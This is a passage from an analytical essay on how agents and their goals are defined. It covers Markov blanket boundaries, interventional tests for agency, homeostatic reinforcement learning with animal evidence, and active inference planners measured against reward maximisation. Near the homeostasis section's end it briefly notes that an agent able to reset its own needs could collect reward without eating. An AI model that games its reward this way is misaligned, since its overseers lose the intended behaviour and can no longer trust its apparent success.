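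Beck and Ramstead would probably accept much of this. They write that Markov blankets are too plentiful to pick out objects, so they add a preference for simple descriptions, and they say that the labels have no special metaphysical significance. Beck made the same point in a comment on Demski's post, where he said that blankets can move and exchange matter, but that every node has one, so an object is defined by the statistics of its blanket. A good label is supposed to help with prediction, but the fitted models are not yet reliable for that, because they use linear dynamics and, without data, soon lose track of which component has which label.

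*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the algorithm to product design, and its derivations do not depend on interpreting a Markov blanket as a physical boundary.

Defining objects by the statistics of their blankets also affects the comparison with reward. Beck and Ramstead argue that, under standard assumptions for inferring rewards from behaviour, agents whose boundaries have the same long-run statistics have the same reward function. If so, an observer cannot tell from what crosses an agent's boundary whether the agent is maximising reward or keeping itself stable, because the same statistics would fit both descriptions.

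### Watching or intervening

Critch's two measures depend on which histories the data contain. In the leaky coin world, if E comes up heads 99% of the time instead of half the time, infiltration falls from 0.036 to 0.005 nats, even though the bypass from E to V is just as strong. If E is always heads, infiltration falls to zero, and an observer would find a perfect boundary despite the bypass. An experimenter who set E by tossing a fair coin would measure 0.036 nats again.

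Incomplete data can also make the inside and outside look connected when neither affects the other, because an unmeasured variable may drive both. Rosas and colleagues therefore say their method guarantees conclusions about what would happen under different circumstances only if the researcher observes the whole system.

*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) draws a related distinction for prediction. A variable's Markov blanket is the best set of predictors in one environment, but a different set, the *stable blanket*, is best across several environments, including new ones. With enough interventions, the Markov blanket converges to the stable blanket. In the house alarm example, the alarm helps predict whether something moved, but making the alarm more sensitive would change that relationship. The paper does not yet show how to find the best set from data.

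Interventions matter even more for deciding whether something is an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it switches to going left. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would produce the same data and the same infiltration while the cheese was mostly on the right, but it would keep turning right after the change.

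This test excludes the stone that Critch's definition seemed to admit. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a set of such experiments is enough to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. But the experimenter must already have a list of variables and a way to measure and change each one. The method can show that the mouse's choice is a decision, but it can't find the boundary between the mouse and its environment. A researcher still has to propose a boundary, and can then test it for leaks by intervening on the environment.

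The two tests can also give different answers about where the agent is. An ordinary thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat most trained reinforcement learning systems the same way, because a policy that no longer learns will not adapt to a change in what its actions do. If the can-collecting robot runs on such a policy, the agent includes the training process, which lies outside any boundary drawn around the robot's body and may have finished before anyone built the robot.

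## The hungry animal: reward defined as a return to balance

Once an agent's boundary has been found, its goal still has to be specified. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually does this by writing the reward. Nobody writes a reward for an animal, so a theory of animal learning has to explain why food is rewarding, and why it is more rewarding before a meal than after one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to balance. They prove that, under certain conditions, an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to balance as it can.

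### Reward as a drop in drive

The model describes the body by a list of regulated variables, such as blood sugar, temperature and water, and gives each one a *set point*, its ideal value. The *drive*, D, is a single number for how far the whole body is from its set points. Reward is the drop in drive from one step to the next:

rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

H is the state of the body. With a single variable, the drive D can be the squared distance from the set point, so an animal that is 4 units short of energy has a drive of 16. Eating two units of food leaves it 2 short and lowers the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 12. The next two units bring it to the set point and give a reward of only 4. If it eats two more, it overshoots, the drive rises to 4 again and the reward is −4.

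The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives, and his theory dominated the study of motivation into the 1950s. Critics objected that animals often act before they have any deficit, that people work for money although it reduces no bodily drive, and that food injected into a vein is not rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin deal with the first two objections by using the drop in drive as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm learns to value whatever leads to a later drop, such as a light that predicts food. To answer the third objection, they need an extra assumption about taste.

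### Why the two goals coincide

Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the first drive minus the last, because every drive in between is subtracted at one step and added back at the next. With a discount factor γ, the cancellation is incomplete:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Each later drive is subtracted in one reward and added back in the next with one more factor of γ, so a fraction 1 − γ of the subtracted amount remains. The left side is the return, and the last bracket is the discounted sum of the animal's deviations from balance. Since the animal cannot change D₀, it can raise the return only by lowering that sum, so the same behaviour is best by both measures.

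The table compares three ways for the animal that is 4 units short to reach its set point.

| Route | Rewards | Discounted deviation (γ = 0.9) | Return (γ = 0.9) | Return (no discount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps of 2 | 12, 4 | 4 | 15.6 | 16 |
| Four steps of 1 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 13.41 | 14.66 | 16 |
| Starve to 10 short, then recover at once | −84, 100 | 100 | 6 | 16 |

Without the discount, nearly starving doesn't lower the animal's total reward as long as it recovers. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount the future to stay stable, and offer this as an explanation of why they do. That conclusion is too strong, because the discount is necessary only if reward is defined, as they define it, as a drop in D. An agent that received −D at every step would get −4 on the first route and −14 on the second without any discounting, and would choose correctly. Keramati and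 Gutkin blur this difference when they illustrate their argument with a walk over a hill. They write that if the walker weighs all moments equally, the summed height depends only on where the walk starts and ends, but this is true of the summed descent, not the summed height.

The proof also assumes that every path it compares either ends at the set point or continues forever with a bounded drive. Death away from the set point breaks this assumption. If an animal's drive stays at 16, living forever gives a discounted deviation of 160, while dying after one step gives 16. Minimising deviation therefore favours death, although the return is zero either way. To avoid this, a modeller has to treat death as a lasting state with a very high drive.

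Keramati and Gutkin argue that an animal can learn to avoid dangerous states without visiting them. They started 100,000 simulated agents 30 units from the set point, with no knowledge of which actions helped. Over 1,500 steps, the agents drifted towards the set point and none strayed more than 61 units from it. But each action moved an agent by only one unit, so it could always turn back. The simulation doesn't show that an animal could learn to avoid dangers where a single mistake can be fatal, such as a cliff or a poisonous berry.

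### What the model explains

The theory accounts for behaviour that disturbs the body's balance at first but helps to maintain it later. In an experiment from 1980 that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

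Hull's theory could not explain this, because warming a body that is already at the right temperature increases drive. But warming up early can reduce total drive over a longer period. Suppose the injection will cool an animal by 2 degrees, and the animal can warm itself by 1 degree beforehand. If it waits, its drive is 0 before the injection and 4 after. If it warms up, its drive is 1 both before and after. With a discount factor of 0.9, total drive is 3.6 for waiting and 1.9 for warming up. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to warm up beforehand.

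In another experiment, from 1969, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that got water by mouth pecked the yellow key more and more, then stopped once they had had enough. Animals that got it through the tube never took up pecking the yellow key, even though water quenched thirst equally well by either route.

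This is awkward for a theory that defines reward as the drop in drive, because water in the stomach lowers the drive. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that animals compute reward from the drop they *expect*, judging by taste. Under this assumption, water that bypasses the mouth gives no reward, and saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, gives more reward than its effect on the body warrants. The assumption fits the data, but the proof then holds only if taste correctly predicts the effect on the body on average.

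More recent work suggests that the body corrects these predictions. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) recorded dopamine neurons, whose bursts of activity are widely thought to teach animals what is rewarding. When thirsty mice drank, 22% of the neurons responded to the licking. A second response, in 39% of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the first sip, when the bottle was gone and water was reaching the blood. Salty water that dehydrates the body produced the first response but not the second.

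The researchers then paired one flavour with water delivered to the stomach and another with saline. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with water, but not when the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after each drinking session. So the brain registers the return to balance and uses it to revise the value of a taste. This supports the idea that taste is a learned forecast. It also shows that the 2014 model was too simple in assigning no reward to water the animal doesn't taste.

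The model predicts that a need raises the value of whatever satisfies it. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested this with 11 mice that had learned one tone for food and another for water. After a night without food, the mice earned the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they earned it on 28% of food trials and 70% of water trials. Dopamine neurons also responded much more strongly to the tone that matched the need. These results fit the model's predicted direction, but mice that could drink freely beforehand still worked for water on more than a quarter of trials. Under the model, this would have to be due to small deficits or habit.

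A squared drive makes the animal averse to risk. When it is 4 units short, two units of food for certain reduce the drive by 12, whereas an even chance of four units or none reduces it by 8 on average. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent likewise preferred a place with steady food to one with the same average but larger swings. People, however, often gamble to avoid a loss, and a squared drive does not predict this. If the animal must either lose two units for certain or take an even chance of losing four, the sure loss raises the drive by 20 and the gamble raises it by 24 on average, so the animal should accept the sure loss. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their model does not yet explain this difference between gains and losses.

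### Where it fits poorly

Sugar's reward is harder than water's to explain as a return to balance. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which mice licked a dry spout or pressed a lever to have glucose or sucrose delivered straight into the stomach. Mice of the same strain would not keep licking for fructose, which has just as many calories. They also learned to prefer a flavour paired with a molecule that resembles glucose but cannot be burned for energy. If reward measured the return to energy balance, fructose should be rewarding and the glucose-like molecule should not. A sensor in the gut that recognises particular sugars explains the results better.

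*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues, by contrast, that food in the stomach does not reinforce actions unless the volumes are large, partly because the effect comes too slowly. It proposes that animals instead learn which flavours precede the effect. This would fit Keramati and Gutkin's emphasis on taste, but it is hard to reconcile with mice that lick a dry spout, which has no flavour to learn about.

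It is also unclear which variables have set points. Berthoud and colleagues report good evidence that animals defend their intake of salt and protein, weak evidence for carbohydrates and little or none for fat. A modeller could use a single set point for total energy, but the fructose result counts against that. Salt is a more promising case, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to it. An animal's current need may not directly determine how much it values food. According to *On the origin of the reward function*, animals partly have to learn which states of need make an outcome worth having.

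Overeating shows how easily the model can be adjusted to fit behaviour it doesn't predict. To explain why animals eat rich food beyond their needs, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the model's reward. With a squared drive and portions of size K, they show that the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K. For example, a bonus of 4 on portions of 2 units makes the animal eat as if its ideal were one unit higher. It would also eat this way if it underestimated how full it was by one unit, so watching it eat is not enough to tell which of the three explanations is right.

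The theory does make riskier predictions. For example, if a lever that used to deliver 1 gram of food starts to deliver an eighth of a gram, animals should press it in a short burst and then settle at a rate between the old one and the burst. Older feedback models predict no burst. But the theory covers only rewards that affect a regulated variable. Keramati and Gutkin leave novelty and social contact as open problems, and note that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin are more hopeful in their 2025 review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. They cite evidence that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates hunger, and a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points.

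### Several needs at once

With a plain sum of squares, thirst doesn't affect the reward for food. Keramati and Gutkin use a more general drive, in which one need can reduce the reward for meeting another. One version is D = √(a⁴ + b⁴), where a and b are the shortages of food and water. If an animal is 4 units short of food but has enough water, D is the squared distance again, and the first two units of food give a reward of 12. If it is also 4 units short of water, they give only 6.1.

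The evidence for such competition is mixed. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) stimulated the brain cells that produce hunger in mice. This strengthened the dopamine response to food and weakened the response to cocaine. That result fits competition, but cocaine meets no bodily need and so lies outside the theory. When Mamaligas and colleagues stimulated the same type of cell, the response to a water tone did not change significantly.

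Needs can also interact in the body. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves temperature away from its set point but helps to clear an infection. An agent that minimises deviation over the long run will accept the fever. They report that researchers have extended the approach to robots and to agents with camera input and many joints. In the simulations, walking emerged as a by-product of having to fetch food.

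The 2014 model assumed that an animal knows its internal state exactly. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption in a simulated forager, which uses active inference instead of a reward for reducing drive. The agent has to manage hunger, thirst and breath with unreliable readings of each. When every reading was correct 65% of the time, it survived 20% of its 60-step trials. When it could make the reading of its most urgent need 90% reliable, while the others fell to 57%, it survived 41%. Sharpening the reading of the *least* urgent need was worse than treating them all alike. Good regulation therefore depends on knowing which need matters now, as well as on having the right set points.

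An agent's drive covers only the needs its designers include. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated one agent that could fetch food and a partner that could not. The first agent did not learn to share, even when it could see how hungry its partner was. It shared only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. When the agents had to infer each other's hunger from outward signs, the pair lasted about 350 steps without the added drive and more than 2,600 with it. The partner's death ended the run for both agents, but a reward made up of drops in drive includes no penalty for ending the run.

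### One objective, written twice

By Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, rewarding a drop in drive favours the same behaviour as penalising the level of drive, D. An agent that receives −D at each step has a return equal to minus the discounted deviation, which is how a thermostat's goal becomes a reward. Once an animal has finished learning, its choices therefore cannot show whether it "really" seeks reward or stability. The two versions may still differ in how fast the animal learns, since rewarding the drop reinforces a helpful bite immediately.

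Reward can also be described as a fall in Friston's surprise. If the probability of finding an animal in state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)), its surprise equals its drive plus a constant. The constant cancels when one state's surprise is subtracted from another's, so a fall in drive is an equal fall in surprise. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, the distribution is a bell curve centred on that point. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that evolution supplied this distribution. They note that the free energy account makes reward redundant, whereas their model has to compute reward because its learning algorithm learns from it.

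Homeostasis therefore explains where an animal's reward comes from, but does not replace reward as a description of animals. The reward is unusual because the value of food depends on the state of the body and the total is bounded. An animal that starts 4 units short can never earn a return above 16, however long it lives, whereas the can-collecting robot earns a point for every can. The animal also cannot gain by making itself hungry to enjoy eating. Going 2 units short and back gives a reward of −4 and then +4 a step later, a net loss of 0.4 at a discount of 0.9.

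This shape limits behaviour only if the agent can reach the set point. A robot with a set point of a billion cans would also have a bounded reward, but it would behave much like a maximiser. An agent that could reset its own needs might also collect the reward without eating. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests this possibility with a reward of this form. Whether bounded needs would make AI systems safer is a separate question.

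### Is the body inside the blanket?

In this theory, reward arises inside the body, while Sutton and Barto's textbook puts reward outside the agent. The two are compatible if "agent" means the learning system rather than the whole animal. The textbook treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, and an animal cannot set its blood sugar at will, so its blood belongs to the environment. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* counts "the dynamics within the body" as part of what the learner interacts with, and *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) models body, environment and agent separately, with the agent sensing the body.

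Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, express this in terms of Markov blankets. In their design, the body and the world lie outside the agent's blanket, and only the agent's model of them lies inside. Signals from the body are sensory states, like sights and sounds. One part of the program simulates the body and the world and passes the agent a list of observations, and the agent passes back an action.

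They conclude that the blanket makes inside and outside conditionally independent. This generally holds only given the blanket's history, because the agent's memory of earlier readings can carry information about the body that the current reading lacks, just as the person in the dark remembers where the door is.

Drawing the boundary at the skin instead puts the regulated variables inside the agent, which fits Friston's picture of a living thing that keeps its own states within a range. With the narrower boundary, the agent stabilises something outside itself, much as a thermostat stabilises the temperature of a room. The placement of the boundary therefore determines whether the goal is a stability objective in the strict sense, one about the agent's *own* states. The theorem holds either way, since it requires a drive and a path and applies equally well to blood sugar, a battery or the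 temperature of a room. Yoshida and colleagues advise against taking the words "internal" and "external" too literally.

Some experimental evidence supports using the narrower boundary to explain what an animal does. When Mamaligas and colleagues stimulated the hunger cells of five well-fed mice, the share of food trials that the mice completed rose from 22% to 65%. Their bodies needed no more food than before, so the mice were acting on a false signal about their bodies.

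## The active inference planner: preferences written as probabilities

Keramati and Gutkin's animal has to compute a reward at every step, even though its aim is balance. Active inference planners use a preferred distribution, C, instead of a reward. The designer writes C to give the probability the agent should have of being in each state. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and chooses the plan whose predictions match C best. The mismatch is the plan's *expected free energy*, G, so a lower G is better.

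### Scoring a plan

The simplest case is an agent that always knows which state it is in. If Q(s | a) is the probability that plan a leads to state s, then Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define

G(a) = Σ Q(s | a) · ln ( Q(s | a) / C(s) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when Q and C are identical and positive otherwise.

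Suppose C gives warm a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. A plan that is certain to lead to cold scores 2.30, and one that is certain to lead to warm scores 0.11. A plan that leads to warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1 scores zero, so the agent prefers it to guaranteed warmth.

Splitting the logarithm explains this odd result:

G(a) = −Σ Q(s | a) · ln C(s) − H[Q]

The first term is the surprise the agent expects, measured against its preferences. H[Q] is the entropy of the predicted states, −Σ Q ln Q, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. A plan that makes warmth certain has an expected surprise of 0.11 and zero entropy. The mixed plan has a higher expected surprise, 0.33, but its entropy is also 0.33, so the two cancel.

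If the agent cannot see the state directly, G has another term, *ambiguity*:

G(a) = Σ Q(s | a) · ln ( Q(s | a) / C(s) ) + Σ Q(s | a) · H[P(o | s)]

H[P(o | s)] measures how unpredictable the observation o is in state s. Suppose C gives two rooms equal probability. The thermometer in the first room always gives the same reading, and the one in the second shows high or low at random. Always choosing the first room scores 0.69, and always choosing the second scores 1.39. The best plan enters the first room with probability two thirds and has the lowest score, 0.29. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare this bias towards predictable observations to a person looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light lets them see whether the keys are there.

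### A reward inside the preferences

A designer who already has a reward R can build it into C:

C(s) = e^(βR(s)) / (sum of e^(βR) over all states)

The number β sets how strongly the agent favours high rewards. Taking logarithms turns −ln C into −βR plus a constant, so

G(a) = −β · (expected reward) − H[Q] + constant

For a fully observed problem, minimising G therefore means maximising expected reward plus a bonus for variety. If one state has a reward of 1 and another 0, C gives the better state a probability of 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the bonus only breaks ties between plans with the same expected reward. When R is minus the hungry animal's drive and β is 1, C is the distribution under which a fall in drive equals a fall in surprise.

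### One step ahead or many

Da Costa and colleagues asked when a planner of this kind acts as well as the best possible reward maximiser. They assumed that the planner knows how the world responds to its actions and that β goes to infinity.

The standard scheme lists every possible sequence of actions and gives each one a weight of e^(−G). It then adds up the weights of the sequences that begin with each action, and takes the action with the largest total. The paper proves that this action is reward-optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further.

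The standard scheme can choose the worse action because it compares sequences of actions fixed in advance. Suppose a robot can wait, which will earn 0.6 points, or search, which takes it to one of two corridors with equal probability. A can worth 1 point is on the left in one corridor and on the right in the other. The robot will see which corridor it is in, so searching earns 1 point if it then turns toward the can. But "search, then turn left" and "search, then turn right" each earn only 0.5 points on average, so the robot waits.

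A newer scheme, *sophisticated inference*, works backwards. It finds the best last action for every state the robot might be in, then the best action before that, assuming the robot will choose well later. In the example, this makes the robot search. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this scheme coincides with backward induction, which dates back to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 analysis of chess. The scheme therefore finds the reward-optimal action over any finite number of steps. When the agent has to infer the state, the result also requires exact inference, which the published version of the scheme does not generally perform.

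The theorem is useful for getting an active inference agent to collect reward, but we learn little from it about a stability objective. In the limit, C puts all its probability on the highest-reward states, and the planner no longer gives up any reward for variety. The two approaches agree because this limit removes the main difference between them.

### Preferring a gamble to both of its outcomes

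The difference is clearest when C gives two states a probability of 0.5 each. Going to either state for certain scores ln 2 (about 0.69), while an even gamble between them scores zero. Lower scores are better, so the planner strictly prefers the gamble.

No fixed reward on the two states can produce this preference. If the states are worth r₁ and r₂, the gamble earns (r₁ + r₂)/2 on average, which is never more than the larger reward. If the rewards are equal, all three options tie. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) similarly shows that no *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current step, makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy.

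This answers a question left open by the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) identifies the axioms a goal must satisfy to be written as reward. One of them, *independence*, implies that an agent indifferent between two outcomes is also indifferent between either of them and a gamble on both. The planner violates independence, so expected free energy with a moderate β, unlike the hungry animal's objective, is not a reward in another form, at least over the same outcomes.

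The axiom about timing, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) calls temporal γ-indifference, also rules out some preferences that satisfy the other four axioms. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), preferences that satisfy those four and depend only on the current state may need a second signal besides reward, a multiplier on the value of everything that comes later.

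### Is the planner cautious?

Da Costa and colleagues (2024) say that expected free energy leads to risk-averse decisions, and recommend this for uses such as robot-assisted surgery. The gamble is evidence against this claim, and so is an example from Kuhn's *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025). A paraglider can climb a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 40% chance. If the climb fails, the paraglider falls into a chasm. If reward is height and the chasm counts as zero, both climbs have an expected reward of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.67. With β at 1, the active inference agent is therefore indifferent, whereas an agent with diminishing returns to height picks the safer mountain.

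Adding a safe hill makes the problem worse. Suppose the hill is 1.2 kilometres high and the paraglider is certain to reach the top. Apart from the shared constant, the safe hill scores −1.2 and each dangerous climb scores −1.27. Because the agent prefers lower scores, it would choose a 40% or 60% chance of falling into the chasm over a safe hill with twice the expected height.

A designer can prevent this by giving the chasm a tiny probability in C, since the logarithm turns a tiny probability into a large penalty. But the caution then comes from the designer's preferences, not from the form of the objective. Kuhn makes a similar point about economics, where a curved utility function supplies the caution. Because active inference has its roots in physics, he doubts that it can allow each agent its own utility function. This doubt seems misplaced, because Sajid and colleagues say explicitly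 that an outcome's reward depends on the creature observing it.

### What a larger state or a changing reward recovers

A fixed reward can still make an agent follow any policy that picks one definite action in each state. The designer gives a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three other kinds of goal: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours and a partial ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes goals that no Markov reward captures, and gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

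For example, suppose a driving robot may keep left on every road or keep right on every road, but must not mix the two. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, with a Markov reward, a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from a list of best actions for each state. If keeping left everywhere and keeping right everywhere are both optimal, then both actions are on the list for every road, so mixing them is also optimal.

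Adding memory to the state solves this problem, because the reward can then depend on which side the robot has been using. It also helps with the gamble. Da Costa and colleagues point out that a state can include the previous action, so a designer could give 1 point only for arriving by a coin toss. This changes what counts as an outcome, because the agent is now rewarded for tossing the coin, not for being in either state. If the agent makes the choice repeatedly, the state could include its previous location and the designer could reward switching. The agent would then spend half its time in each state, but in a perfectly predictable order.

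The most useful thing for an agent with a stability objective to remember is a running total. *The syntax and semantics of goals* cites work that adds such a total to the state so that the agent can aim to keep its return within a given range. Keeping the return in that range is a stability goal in the ordinary sense, and reinforcement learning can handle it with a larger state.

Another option is to let the reward change. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that are curved functions of how often the agent visits each state. Milosevic and colleagues place expected free energy in this class. Zahavy and colleagues confirm that a fixed reward cannot, in general, express these goals. They then treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy to earn reward and the other keeps changing the reward to the first player's disadvantage.

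For the divergence from C, the changing reward for a state is ln(C/Q) plus a constant, where Q is the share of time the agent spends there. If an agent with C = (0.5, 0.5) spends 70% of its time in the first state, that state's reward is −0.34 and the other's is 0.51, so the agent gains by moving to the second. When the shares are equal, the rewards are too, and every policy earns the same. Fixing the reward at that point would not keep the agent in balance, because the reward would no longer change when the agent drifted.

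### Tests against reinforcement learning

Active inference agents and reward maximisers can both value information. Advocates credit active inference with curiosity as well as goals, since G can also be written as expected surprise about observations minus the information the agent expects to gain. A reward maximiser values information when it can use it. Kuhn discusses a maze where one arm holds a reward of 1, another a punishment of −1, and a cue elsewhere shows which is which. The agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm once inside. In an earlier comparison, Sajid and co-workers reported that an expected utility agent ignores the cue. Kuhn replies that guessing earns 0 on average and reading the cue first earns 1, so an agent that compares whole plans will read it.

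Sajid and colleagues compared three agents on a modified version of FrozenLake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through the ice. One used active inference. Another used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, and the third used Bayesian reinforcement learning, which keeps track of the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. All three performed adequately when the grid stayed the same. When it changed, they report that the active inference agent did better because it plans as it goes.

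They then removed the reward. The active inference agent still explored and improved its model of the grid, while the Q-learning agent did not. But the Bayesian agent explored much as the active inference agent did. This suggests that exploration depends on representing uncertainty and acting on it, and does not require free energy in particular. The comparison with Q-learning is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because researchers often add a bonus for novelty to such agents.

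In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) tested their agent on harder control problems. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car earns reward only when it gets up a hill, the agent reached optimal performance in one trial, while versions that ignored information gain or simply sought uncertainty usually failed. On another task with rare rewards, all the versions did about equally well. The agent also needed fewer attempts to learn to make a simulated cheetah run and flip than a leading algorithm that builds no model of the world, though this comparison partly measures the benefit of having a model. In a maze without rewards, they compared the agent only with random movement.

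*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) has the broadest results. It states that active inference had not previously brought major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. It reports an algorithm that ranks above its competitors on average across 19 simulated control tasks, though it only matches the best on some of them. One competitor is the same algorithm without the active inference component. The table gives their average ranks by final return, where 1 is best.

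| Tasks | With active inference | Without it | Algorithms ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (7) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Walking and running bodies (7) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Similar bodies, seen through a camera (5) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5 |

The method improves average performance in all three groups of tasks and takes about 12% more computing time. The gain comes from a compressed representation of the situation, which helps the agent predict its returns. The algorithm has no explicit term for expected free energy and no separate term for information gain. Its preferred distribution is proportional to the exponential of the benchmark's return. The researchers also got better results from adding random noise to the actions than from rewarding a varied policy. The results therefore support an idea from active inference about perception, but give no evidence that agents do better when preferences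 replace reward.

### Where expected free energy comes from

Advocates often justify the planner by saying that an agent that minimises variational free energy now must also minimise it in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examine this argument in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) and conclude that expected free energy is not variational free energy extended into the future. If p̃ is the agent's model with its preferences built in, the two candidates are

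free energy of the future = average of [ ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

expected free energy = average of [ ln q(s) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

The first uses the belief the agent will have after making the observation, as variational free energy does, while the second uses the belief it has beforehand. They differ by exactly the expected information gain, so the curiosity that advocates value comes from this change in the definition.

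For example, an agent can turn over either a card that shows how a hidden coin landed or a blank one. If its preferences concern only its observations and it likes all three possible readings (heads, tails and blank) equally, the free energy of the future is the same for both cards, but expected free energy is 0.69 lower for the informative one. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), adds that the free energy of the future is still an upper bound on surprise, now for future observations, and that expected free energy is not.

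The critics propose replacing expected free energy with the *free energy of the expected future*, which has a cleaner derivation and still contains an information term. When beliefs are exact and preferences concern only observations, this objective equals the divergence between predicted and preferred observations and has no penalty for ambiguity. Tschantz and colleagues used it in their experiments, so their results are not direct evidence for expected free energy.

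Champion, Bowman and colleagues found in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the literature uses four formulas for expected free energy that are not always equivalent. A definition that compares predicted with preferred *states* has a justification, but only two of the formulas follow from it. All four follow, two of them as upper bounds, from a definition that compares predicted with preferred *observations*, but nobody has rigorously justified that definition.

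The second definition also limits the preferences a designer can set. Suppose a thermometer is right 60% of the time, and the designer wants it to read "warm" 80% of the time. Even a room that is always warm produces that reading only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching preference over states gives warm a probability of 2 and cold a probability of −1, which is impossible. Champion and colleagues stress that working agents can use preferences over states or over observations without trouble. Problems arise when a designer needs both, or assumes that results for one carry over to the other.

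The 2024 paper by Da Costa and colleagues tries to derive expected free energy from physics instead, by assuming that an agent responds deterministically to its environment. It claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets its assumptions can be rewritten as active inference. But in the derivation, an agent's "preferences" are the probabilities of what will happen to it, given its history. As with the soup, the theory defines preferences by behaviour, so the planner has to be judged by what it does.

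### Beliefs, goals and conflicts between goals

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, sees active inference as half of a theory of agency. He argues that it contains expected utility maximisation as a special case, in which an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its preferred probability and the value of information is set aside. When the agent observes its state directly, the information it expects to gain is exactly the entropy of its predicted states, so setting aside the value of information also removes the preference for the gamble.

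Conversely, Kuhn shows that an expected utility maximiser with a limited capacity to deliberate, measured in nats, has the same objective as active inference in fully observed problems. In partly observed problems, its objective is the free energy of the expected future. Which theory contains the other therefore depends on what one allows to be added to each.

Ngo likes active inference mainly because it unites beliefs with goals. Expected utility theory keeps them separate, although an agent builds both from the same concepts and has to revise both when those concepts change. In active inference, a goal is a belief so rigid that the agent finds it easier to act to make it true than to give it up when observations conflict with it. This is an attractive account of how goals might develop, but the planner does not implement it. Champion and colleagues insist that the preferred distribution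 is not part of the agent's model of the world and that confusing the two leads to errors. In the planner, Q and C are both probability distributions over the same states, but the agent learns Q, while a designer usually writes C.

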